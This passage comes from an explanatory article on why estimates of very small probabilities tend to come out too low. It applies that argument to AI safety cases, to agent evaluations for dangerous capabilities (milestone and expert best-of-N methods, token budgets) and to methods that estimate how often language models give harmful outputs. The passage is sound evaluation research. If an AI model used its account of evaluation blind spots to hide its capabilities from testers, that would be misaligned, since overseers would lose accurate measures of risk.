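| 1 | 0.92 p | 0.78 p | 0.61 p |
| 2 | 0.63 p | 0.38 p | 0.14 p |
| 3 | 0.25 p | 0.09 p | 0.011 p |

Deleting high results turns the apparent bias into a true bias, which more runs can't remove. When the tail is very heavy, even a few deletions can lower the mean a lot. In the two-channel simulation, removing the 100 highest of the six million estimates would lower the mean by about three quarters.

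The median and the average logarithm vary much less than the mean from one set of runs to the next, but they describe the typical result of a particular simulation method, which depends on the method's settings. In ideal splitting, for example, adding replicas raises the median towards p, although the simulated system stays the same. A stable median shows that the analyst has measured the typical result accurately, but it is little guide to how far that result is below p.

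An outlier is still worth investigating, because it may come from a programming error. But the analyst should check some ordinary runs just as carefully, since looking for errors only among the high results would remove mistakes that raise the estimate and leave those that lower it. If the outlier is valid, its path through the simulation may show a route that the other runs missed. The analyst can then aim a new sampler at that route or change the progress score to favour it.

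## Why is an estimate that is too low dangerous for a claim of inability?

An estimate that is too low makes a claim of inability look better supported than it is. The same error does little harm to a claim that an event can happen. If an engineer estimates the chance of a failure at one in a million and the true chance is one in 100,000, the engineer is still right that the failure is possible.

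### A lower bound without an upper bound

Suppose an estimate can't be negative and averages p. If a fraction s of runs return at least a times p, those runs contribute at least s × a × p to the average. They can't contribute more than p, so s is at most 1/a. This bound, Markov's inequality, holds however skewed the estimates are.

The inequality gives a lower confidence bound on p. At most one run in 20 returns an estimate of 20p or more, so dividing the estimate by 20 gives a number below p at least 95% of the time. An estimate of 10⁻³ therefore supports the claim that p is above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

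*Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) uses this inequality to compute a lower bound on the probability that a network of linked variables gives to a set of observations. Earlier methods needed a number of samples inversely proportional to that probability, which is infeasible when it is below 10⁻²⁰. Markov's inequality gives a valid bound even with one sample. With several independent runs, the analyst can take the lowest estimate and divide it by a smaller number. At 95% confidence, the divisor is 20 for one run and about 2.7 for three. However, the bound is not guaranteed to be close to the true probability.

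No such inequality limits how often an estimate falls far below p. An estimator that returns a million times p in one run out of a million, and zero in all the others, is unbiased and never negative. Its estimate is below p 99.9999% of the time, and similar estimators can bring that figure as close to 100% as we like. So although a high estimate is evidence that the event is fairly likely, a low estimate may be the usual result even when the event's probability is high.

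The same imbalance between lower and upper bounds appears in other fields. *Probabilistic Model Counting with Short XORs*, a 2017 paper on counting the solutions of logical formulas, treats the two bounds as separate problems and the lower bound as much easier. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain why in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*. They estimate the total probability that a statistical model gives to some data, summed over all the hidden causes the model allows. Finding some causes that contribute a lot is enough for a lower bound, but an upper bound requires showing that no other causes contribute a lot.

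They get upper bounds for data they simulated, because they know the hidden cause that produced the data and can run the calculation backwards from it. They know of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data.

### Two worlds that give the same data

No calculation can get an upper bound from the same draws unless the analyst also knows something about the outcomes that the sampler hardly ever produces. We can prove this by comparing two possible worlds.

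In both worlds the analyst makes n draws from the same changed distribution. In world 1 the event is a set of outcomes A, with probability p. In world 2 the event also includes a separate route B, which has probability q under the original distribution and ε under the changed one. With the same random numbers, the two worlds give the same draws, weights and hits unless a draw lands in B, which happens with probability at most nε.

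Suppose a formula turns the data into a 95% upper confidence bound that is valid in both worlds. In world 2 it must return at least p + q in at least 95% of runs. World 1 gives the same data except in a fraction nε of runs, so the formula must also return at least p + q in at least 95% − nε of runs there, even though the right answer in world 1 is p.

In the two-tail example, B is the lower tail. With the sampler centred on 4, only one in 78 million runs of 10,000 draws would differ between the two worlds.

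The original distribution gives outcomes below −0.75 a probability of about 0.23, but the sampler draws them only about once in a million samples, so 99% of runs contain none. If the analyst knows nothing about what happens below −0.75, a valid 95% upper bound must be at least 0.22 in 94% of runs. This is true even if only the upper tail counts and the true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the 5,000 hits and 2% error bar don't lower the bound.

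The proof leaves two ways to support a claim of inability. The analyst may have a reason, from outside the data, to think that B can't lead to the event. Or the analyst can draw from the original distribution, where ε equals q, so a route much more likely than 1/n has little chance of being missed.

### A rule that accepts low estimates

Skew alone can make a simple test unreliable, even when the estimator hasn't missed a route. Suppose a regulator accepts a system if the estimate from one run is below a limit L. If the estimates are log-normal with log-scale spread σ, a system whose true probability is r times the limit passes with probability Φ(σ/2 − (ln r)/σ).

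| True probability | Accepted if σ = 1 | Accepted if σ = 2 | Accepted if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the limit | almost never | 0.7% | 21% |
| 100 times the limit | 0.002% | 10% | 49% |
| 10 times the limit | 4% | 44% | 77% |
| At the limit | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| A tenth of the limit | 99.7% | 98% | 99% |

At σ = 3, the rule accepts a system at ten times the limit about 77% of the time and rejects one at a tenth of the limit about 1% of the time. It nearly always errs by accepting a system that is over the limit, which is the dangerous mistake.

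Passing the test is therefore very weak evidence of safety. Suppose the regulator starts with even odds that a system is ten times over the limit or ten times under it. A pass lowers the chance that it is over the limit only from 50% to 44%, while a failure raises it to 95%.

The size of a passing estimate can even reverse the conclusion. The dangerous system, which is ten times over the limit, has a median estimate of 0.11 L, while the safe system's is about 0.001 L. An estimate of 0.1 L, though well under the limit, is about three times as likely to come from the dangerous system as from the safe one. An estimate of 0.001 L favours the safe system, but only by about 3.4 to 1.

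Retesting makes this worse if the developer can choose when to retest. If the developer is allowed a second run after a failure and needs only one pass, the system that is ten times over the limit will be accepted 95% of the time.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The regulator in this example at least knows what form the error takes, whereas an analyst who may have missed a route doesn't, and has to judge how likely they are to have missed one.

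Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to think about this. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

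The argument can fail if the simulation runs miss a route to the event. Say the estimate is 10⁻⁹, and the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the runs missed a route with a probability of 10⁻⁴. That possibility adds 10⁻⁵, 10,000 times the estimate. Lowering the estimate to 10⁻¹² with more computing would still leave the total at about 10⁻⁵. Even a 1% chance of missing a route with a probability of 10⁻⁶ adds 10⁻⁸, ten times the original estimate. These inputs are guesses, but the 10⁻⁹ estimate is worth quoting only if the analyst can defend far smaller ones.

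Models sometimes leave out a route to the outcome. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers understood the physics and knew the stakes. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in a risk argument can also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated, but when the estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value is higher. In one of their own examples, however, fixing the flaw did not raise the estimate. A safety analysis for a particle collider had put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would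 be around to observe the alternative. They repaired the argument and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year. The flaw still mattered, because until someone repaired the argument, nobody could know whether the estimate would rise or fall.

A low estimate can still have value under the formula. Adding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses reduces the chance that both fail, but ten more runs of the same sampler don't provide such an argument.

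### Stopping early and trying often

The common habit of stopping a simulation once its results look stable increases the danger. Suppose an estimator returns a tenth of the true probability p in nine runs out of ten and 9.1 times p in the other. An analyst makes five runs, stops if they all agree, and otherwise continues to 100 runs and averages them all. About 59% of analysts get five low results and report 0.1 p. Those who continue report about p on average, which is not high enough to offset the low reports, so the average report across all analysts is about half of p.

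The stopping rule has turned an apparent bias into a true one, because the results that would correct a low average also make the data look unstable. Analysts who see such a result keep sampling, which dilutes its effect on the average, but they stop if they don't see one.

The other habit is to quote a probability per attempt for something that people will attempt many times. If the chance of success really is 10⁻⁹, a million attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one success. If there is also a 10% chance of a missed route with probability 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one success rises to about 10%, because a million attempts would succeed by such a route about 100 times on average. Treating the attempts as independent draws with the combined probability of 10⁻⁵ would wrongly make a success nearly certain, since all the attempts depend on whether the same route exists.

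Tests usually involve far fewer attempts than real use. A route with a probability of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but we should expect it ten times in ten million uses. This assumes that users try things at random, but people who want the dangerous result will look for the route, and once they find it, they can reuse it and tell others.

### How much can a margin absorb?

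An estimate that is too low isn't always dangerous, because it can be wrong by a factor of ten without changing any decision. In the work of Grosse and colleagues, an error of a few units in the natural logarithm doesn't matter, even though three units is a factor of 20. Skew is also unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between an estimate of 10⁻⁹ and a limit of 10⁻⁴. Even with σ = 3, a system exactly at the limit would give an estimate that low in only about 1% of runs.

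If σ is known, a safety margin can compensate for the skew. To keep the chance of accepting any system above the limit to at most 5%, the regulator can require the estimate to be below L divided by exp(σ²/2 + 1.645σ). That divisor is about 9 for σ = 1, 200 for σ = 2 and 12,500 for σ = 3. A small error in σ matters, because the margin must be more than eleven times larger if σ is 3.5 instead of 3.

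Overestimates do harm too, since they can keep a useful system out of use, and a wide margin makes them common. With the margin of 12,500, the regulator would reject about 81% of systems that are ten times under the limit. If half of all systems are ten times over the limit and half are ten times under, and if a wrong rejection is as harmful as a wrong acceptance, this rule is no better than the one without a margin. The margin is worth having only if wrong acceptances are more harmful. For a dangerous capability they presumably are, but that is a judgment about consequences and can't be derived from statistics.

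Requiring more runs is more efficient. If the regulator requires each of ten independent runs to give an estimate below L, with no margin, then at σ = 3 the rule accepts only 7% of systems that are ten times over the limit and rejects 11% of those that are ten times under it. The rule works because a dangerous system occasionally produces a high estimate, which is informative by Markov's inequality, and ten runs give it ten chances to do so.

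All of this applies to skew of a known size. In the two-tail example, ten runs would agree to within a few per cent, so σ would appear to be 0.02 and the margin calculated from it would be about 3%, even though the estimate was 44 times too low.

### Inability claims in AI safety cases

Developers and governments make inability claims about AI systems in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. An early sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks an inability claim down into capability red lines and offers evidence that the system doesn't cross them.

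*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller version for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then narrows this down to specific dangers, such as a person without technical expertise using the system to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It represents each danger by test tasks, mostly hacking exercises in which the system must find a hidden string of text. If the system scores below a threshold on these tasks, the developer argues that it can't do the dangerous thing either.

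The template sets no numerical limit on risk. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because they think that nobody can yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably and that a number would suggest more rigour than exists. That is a fair reason, but without a number, readers can't compare the test results with a stated probability or work out how large an error would overturn the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues also note that their claims are binary, with each treated as 100% true once supported, and suggest attaching probabilities to them in future work.

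The template does include a safeguard against test scores that are too low. Evaluators should elicit the system's best performance by improving its prompts, giving it tools and training it further, until these efforts bring diminishing returns. This is like stopping a simulation when its estimate plateaus, although the evaluators are looking for the best result rather than an average. Every technique the evaluators know can reach diminishing returns even when one they don't know would work much better. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may keep such improvements secret, and that states may have better training data. They recommend setting conservative thresholds to account for this, but how conservative these need to be depends on the size of an improvement that the evaluators haven't seen.

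Evaluators also test the easiest dangerous tasks first, because a system that fails at those probably can't manage harder ones. A low score on an easy task is better evidence that the system can't do a hard task than a low estimate on the hard task itself, because it doesn't require measuring a tiny probability. But the inference fails if there is a way to do the hard task that avoids the easy one, which is another case of the missed-route problem.

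In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in this template. For a fragment with seven components that must all hold, they found that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that developers can reach this where the components depend on judgments about the future. Even at 95% confidence, the second term in the formula of Ord and colleagues could be significant. If the harmful event has a one-in-a-thousand chance when the argument is wrong, the 5% doubt adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the event's probability.

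Barrett and colleagues distinguish this confidence from the strength of the claim. A developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or that the probability of harm above a certain size is at most some percentage. The second claim is weaker, but it is easier to support and gives critics something definite to test.

Feakins and colleagues object to arguing that a system is safe because its developer tested it and found no problem. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. In the terms of the two-worlds proof, those decisions are knowledge from outside the data. They give engineers reason to think that an aircraft can't fail in certain ways, including ways that no test flight would have revealed.

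OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats one-time attempts to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. OpenAI also adds safety margins, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The framework's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But its rules for accepting risk set no maximum probability for such an incident, and describe the capability levels in words rather than numbers.

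Other developers organise the process differently. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, a commentary on these documents, Anthropic's policy centres on recurring risk reports with external review, while Google DeepMind's starts with early-warning tests and ends with a decision on whether to accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By then OpenAI could no longer claim that its newest model, Astra, was unable to carry out cyberattacks. Its *Path to Astra*, published the same month, reports that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction.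 The case for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards. But a claim that safeguards will almost never fail is also a claim about a small probability, and testers who find no way around them may not have tried the right one.

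## Do estimates of AI agents' success rates come out too low?

Researchers checked two methods for estimating how often AI agents complete very hard tasks. Both gave estimates that were too low, but skew was not the main cause. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, open files or use the web. An estimate of its success rate can be too low because of skew, because the method ignores some of the ways to succeed, or because the test gave the agent less help or computing power than it would have in use. Repeating the same test many times helps only with skew.

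### Milestones and expert choices

Phuong and colleagues introduced both methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) to estimate success rates for tasks that an agent might never complete in a practical number of attempts. They first let the agent attempt the whole task several times. If it never succeeded, they used the milestone method, which divides the task into stages that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, the agent downloads the software, creates the wallet and generates an address. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and records how often it completes that stage. Multiplying these success rates gives an estimate for the whole task.

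This is much like splitting, except that a person chooses the thresholds and nothing guarantees that an agent has to pass them all.

When the agent couldn't get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible next messages, and the program sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the i-th message multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These factors add up to 1 over an endless list, so they can serve as prior probabilities for the expert's choice.

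As a last resort, they used the probability that the model assigned to one human-written solution, which leaves out every other solution.

### Four milestones with ten attempts each

Suppose a task has four milestones, the agent completes each with probability 0.1, and the evaluator makes ten attempts at each. The true success rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Each evaluation yields one estimate, so it counts as one run.

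The product of the four observed fractions is zero if any milestone has no successes. A single milestone has at least one success in 65% of evaluations, so all four do in 0.65⁴, or 18%. The estimate is zero in the other 82%. The smallest possible product above zero is (1/10)⁴, which is exactly the true rate, so no nonzero estimate is too low. About 2% of evaluations get exactly one success at every milestone and match the true rate, and about 16% give estimates that are too high. The nonzero estimates average 5.6 times the true rate, so the average over all evaluations, including the zeros, equals the true rate, and the plain product is unbiased.

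The milestone product is still much better than direct simulation. If the stages are equally long and a full attempt ends at its first failure, 40 attempts at single milestones take about as long as 36 attempts at the whole task. Those 36 attempts would have a 0.4% chance of producing any success, and the resulting estimate would have a relative error of about 1,700%, compared with 350% for the milestone product.

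*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that the product of the milestone estimates never has a larger variance than direct simulation, if the whole task is attempted as many times as each milestone. The paper's formula for the variance of a product is approximate and gives a relative error of only 190% in this example, but the exact formula leads to the same conclusion.

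Phuong and colleagues started from a uniform prior for each milestone, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test. After k successes in n attempts, the average of the updated distribution is (k + 1)/(n + 2). They multiplied these averages instead of using the plain product, which changes the direction of the error in the example. In the table, p is the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

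| | Plain product | With uniform priors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations below p | 82% | 8% |
| Median estimate | 0 | 5.8 p |
| Mean estimate | p | 7.7 p |
| Estimate if every attempt fails | 0 | 0.48 p |

The prior pulls the estimate of each milestone's rate towards one half. If the true rate is 0.1, the estimate averages 1/6, and the product of these estimates averages 7.7 times the true value for four milestones and about 60 times for eight. If the agent completes each of four milestones 90% of the time, the prior instead lowers the average estimate to 48%, when the true success rate is 66%. So the prior prevents misleading zeros, but it introduces a true bias whose size and direction depend on rates that the evaluator doesn't know.

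More attempts reduce both problems. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the plain product is almost never zero and has a relative error of 64%. By the log-normal law, about 60% of evaluations would still come out low. The uniform prior would then raise the average by only about 35%.

### When the agent finds another way

Højmark and colleagues tested the methods on ten tasks where they could measure the success rate directly. They say the tasks come mainly from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, but their list marks only four as adapted from it. The tasks involved running code, working in a terminal and solving logic or math problems. The agents used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, both current in 2024.

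For each task, they made 100 full attempts and took 100 samples at each milestone. At every milestone after the first, each sample started from a randomly chosen attempt that had passed the previous milestone. They graded the full attempts in two ways. Under the strict grading, an attempt succeeded only if it gave the correct answer at every milestone, in the set order, and a correct final answer. Under the other, only the final answer counted, which is usually what matters in practice.

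| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Full attempts, strict grading | Full attempts, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
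| Collatz sequence | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Food sales | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

With strict grading, the milestone estimates were close to the measured rates, and only one task's measured rate fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and the measured rates of seven tasks were above their intervals.

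The measured rates are uncertain, because each is based on 100 attempts. The one miss under strict grading, for the agent-script task, comes from a single success. If the true rate had been 0.3%, the upper limit of the interval, there would have been a 26% chance of at least one success. Two of the seven misses under the other grading, for the marathon and Collatz tasks, are also well within sampling error. But chance can't plausibly explain the results for the scavenger hunt, the freon task and the food-sales task.

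Skew can't explain them either. These tasks have high success rates and 100 samples per milestone, so the estimates should have relative errors of roughly 10% or less. The difference arises because the milestone method doesn't count some routes to success. In the scavenger hunt, 79 full attempts reached the right final answer, but only 46 of them submitted every milestone correctly and in order.

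An agent can take many such routes. It may complete the milestones in a different order, skip one, or guess an intermediate result. In one task, an agent solved a running-speed problem in marathons per hour, while the milestone was in kilometres per hour. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another, which favours the milestone method. They expect the bias to be larger in work such as debugging a big program, where an agent could sensibly start in several places.

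This is a true bias, because even with a million samples at each milestone, the scavenger-hunt estimate would settle near 46%, with a narrower interval around it. The method estimates the probability of success by one route, which is the wrong quantity if other routes matter. When *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record of failed milestone tests can establish, it explicitly requires that the agent can't skip a milestone and that no alternative route exists.

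The starting points can also bias the estimate. In the agent-script task, only seven of the 100 samples passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and every sample for the second milestone continued from one of these seven. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, higher than the rate they had measured under either grading. A splitting run that keeps only a few ancestors has a similar weakness, but a human-written start has the further problem that the agent might never have produced that solution itself.

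### Why expert best-of-N comes out low

The expert method did much worse. Its estimates were below the measured success rates on all ten tasks and showed little relation to how hard the tasks were. It estimated a 0.2% success rate for an agent that solved the freon problem in 91% of attempts.

Højmark and colleagues explain this by treating the method as a form of importance sampling. The expert's choices make success more common, so the estimate needs a weight to correct for that. If nearly all of the model's possible messages at some step would make progress, the expert has hardly changed anything, and the weight for that step should be close to 1. But the formula's factor for a step can't exceed 1/2, even when the expert accepts the first message on the list.

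The error therefore grows with every step, however easy the step is. An agent that takes ten steps and needs no help gets an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. For 20 steps, the limit is about 1 in a million. In the repeated-doubling task, the agent only had to submit 1, then keep doubling the number and submitting the result. It succeeded in 96% of full attempts, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, which is what the formula gives for eight steps when the expert always takes the first message.

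No fixed formula can convert these estimates into real success rates. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end. Each step halves the estimate but barely changes the real success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task gets the same estimate as a hard one, even though its real success rate is still higher.

Their test was small, with three attempts per task and 16 messages to choose from at each step. They also left failed attempts out of the average, and including them would have made the estimates even lower. In principle the factor can also be too high. If only one message in 100 would make progress, but one happens to appear second on the list, the formula multiplies by 1/6 instead of about 1/100. The low estimates come from long sequences of fairly easy steps, so the method could overestimate the success rate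 on a task with one very hard step.

### Agents that run out of budget

A correct count of successes in full attempts can still give a misleading success rate if the evaluator stops the agent too early. Højmark and colleagues, for example, counted an attempt as a failure if the agent hadn't finished within 30 messages, so even their measured rates apply only to agents with that limit.

In tests reported in *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of such limits by varying how many tokens an agent could use on a task. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) In AISI's set of narrow hacking exercises, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when allowed at least ten million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. Raising the limit from one million to ten million improved performance on two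 public sets of programming tasks by about 25%.

The token limit affects long tasks most. Across 289 programming and hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's simulated networks takes an expert around 20 hours to break into, and no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who ran that test a thousand times with a limit of ten million would probably have seen a thousand failures. The estimated success rate would have been close to zero with a narrow error bar, and correct for agents with that limit, but not for an attacker who could use more tokens.

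Token budgets also change estimates of progress. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. But on a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work.

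Letting an agent work longer on one attempt can raise the chance that the attempt succeeds. Making more separate attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds, without changing the success rate per attempt. An agent with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. A report of an agent's success rate therefore needs to include how long each attempt could last and how many attempts the rate covers.

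An evaluator can tell the causes of a low figure apart by changing one thing at a time:

- If skew is responsible, more samples at the same milestones will bring the average up, though perhaps in sudden jumps.
- If the milestones exclude some routes, more samples won't help, but full attempts graded only on the final answer will succeed more often than the product predicts.
- If the agent had too little help or computing power, those full attempts will fail too, and the rate will rise only with better tools, better instructions or a larger budget.

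The second check is limited because it requires successful full attempts, and evaluators use milestones when those are too rare to count. They can still try the check on easier versions of the task, or on stronger agents, to see whether successful attempts follow the expected order.

AISI now tests the most advanced models at several budgets and reports how performance changes with the budget, instead of a single score. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that makes a test informative, by checking whether raising the budget further still lets the model complete harder tasks.

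Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe tests that start agents from prepared milestones as common in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Other tests use milestones only to give partial credit. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests agents that gather and present information from the web, reports the average share of checkpoints completed alongside the rate of complete success. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) does the same with subgoals for agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Averaging avoids the problems of multiplying, but the result isn't a success probability. An agent that always completes the first three of four checkpoints but never the last gets 75% partial credit and has a success rate of zero.

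### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have also tried to estimate how often language models produce particular rare outputs. This is easier to study than an agent's success on a long task. Anyone with access to the model's internals can calculate the probability of each text it writes, which makes importance sampling possible. Published results show shortfalls of the kind described above for some methods, but not all.

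In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often very small models, with one, two or four layers, would give a chosen token as their top prediction on random inputs. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, they ran each model on about four billion inputs, but each estimation method could use only about 65,000.

Many of the methods often estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's main measure of error is undefined for a zero estimate, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them. The formula removed the zeros and corrected general tendencies to be too high or too low. Fitting it required the true probabilities of other tokens, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. The scores therefore show which methods' estimates are informative, but not how often the raw estimates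 were too low.

Importance sampling did best after this correction. On the largest model, its better version had an average loss of 1.48, the same as being 3.8 times too low on every token or 11 times too high, because the measure penalizes underestimates more heavily. Wu and Hilton warn that importance sampling will probably return zero if its search can't find an input that triggers the output. They also tried methods that don't need such an input because they extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, but these were less accurate.

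In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful response to each of a few hundred or a few thousand questions, then predict the highest such probability among tens of thousands of new questions. To make the prediction, they convert each probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rank, and extend the line.

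These forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the questions, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues call both methods biased because they expect an unbiased method to be too low half the time, which is Birnbaum's median-unbiasedness rather than unbiasedness in the usual sense. In a separate test on choosing between two models for generating attacks, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they predicted. Extrapolation can therefore err in either direction, depending on how well the fitted curve matches the tail.

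But most of their experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. They point out that a model can word the same information in many other ways. A forecast that is accurate for that sentence may therefore be far below the probability of a harmful answer in any wording, much as the milestone method can be accurate for one route but underestimate the total probability of success.

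The most encouraging results come from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more likely to answer harmful questions, sampled responses from this unsafe version, and weighted them to estimate the original model's behaviour. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 responses per question from the original model, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that a single response per question can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but in 10,000 tries it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

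Their comparison leaves out questions for which none of the 10,000 ordinary responses were harmful. If the true probability of a harmful response is 1 in 100,000, this happens about 90% of the time. The agreement therefore supports the method down to probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, but provides little evidence about its much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² that Angell and colleagues report for one question.

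Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested rarer outputs, with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹ that they could establish independently. They trained a copy of the model to produce the output more often, then sampled from that copy. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. They reported the range containing 95% of estimates because a small set of estimates can miss the rare, very large errors that dominate an average squared error. This measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so it doesn't show whether most estimates were low.

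Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which starts from one text and makes a series of small changes to it. The method never found the rarer outputs, those with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They think this is because small changes often fail to reach an isolated group of texts, which is a version of the missed-route problem.

The clearest example of skew is in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), which applies the weighted ensemble method, a relative of splitting that Højmark and colleagues had recommended for agents. The model writes many responses at once. The method pauses them at set points, sorts them into groups, and copies or drops responses so that each group has about the same number. Each response carries a share of the total probability, which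 keeps the estimator unbiased however the groups are chosen.

In one experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. When Liu and colleagues sorted unfinished stories into groups at random, 91% of runs returned zero, but the mean of all runs was 73% above the reference value. The nonzero runs must therefore have averaged about 20 times the reference value. Grouping the stories by the model's internal activity, and later by a toxicity score, cut the share of zeros to between 3% and 9% and brought the means within 5% of the reference value.

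That agreement is partly luck. The reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it has a relative error of 28%. Estimates from single runs with the better grouping still had a standard deviation more than 1.5 times their mean. If these estimates were log-normally distributed, about 70% of them would be too low.

Liu and colleagues also compared four methods on harmful questions put to Llama-3.1-8B. For disinformation and for hate or harassment, all four methods' averages were 14% to 79% below the reference values, though these events weren't very rare, with probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%. For questions about illegal goods, with a probability of 0.25%, one method returned zero every time and the other three were too high. Five runs per method are too few to tell how much of the shortfall comes from skew and how much from missed routes.

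Another of their experiments separates the two better. They set up two importance-sampling methods to estimate how often a story's toxicity score would reach 5, and both came within 8% of the reference. When they reused the same samples to estimate how often the score would reach at least 3, both estimates were about 60% too low. The samplers had learned to produce the most toxic stories and rarely produced those scoring between 3 and 5. The weighted ensemble always continues stories with the original model's probabilities, and its estimates for the lower threshold were within 1% to 14% of the reference. Liu and colleagues have so far tested it on single responses, not on agents that work on a task for hours.

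## What would justify an upper bound?

The two-worlds proof shows that an upper bound requires either many draws from the original distribution, which take a lot of testing, or outside knowledge, which is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The methods below differ in how much testing they avoid and what the analyst has to assume to avoid it.

### Complete attempts with no success

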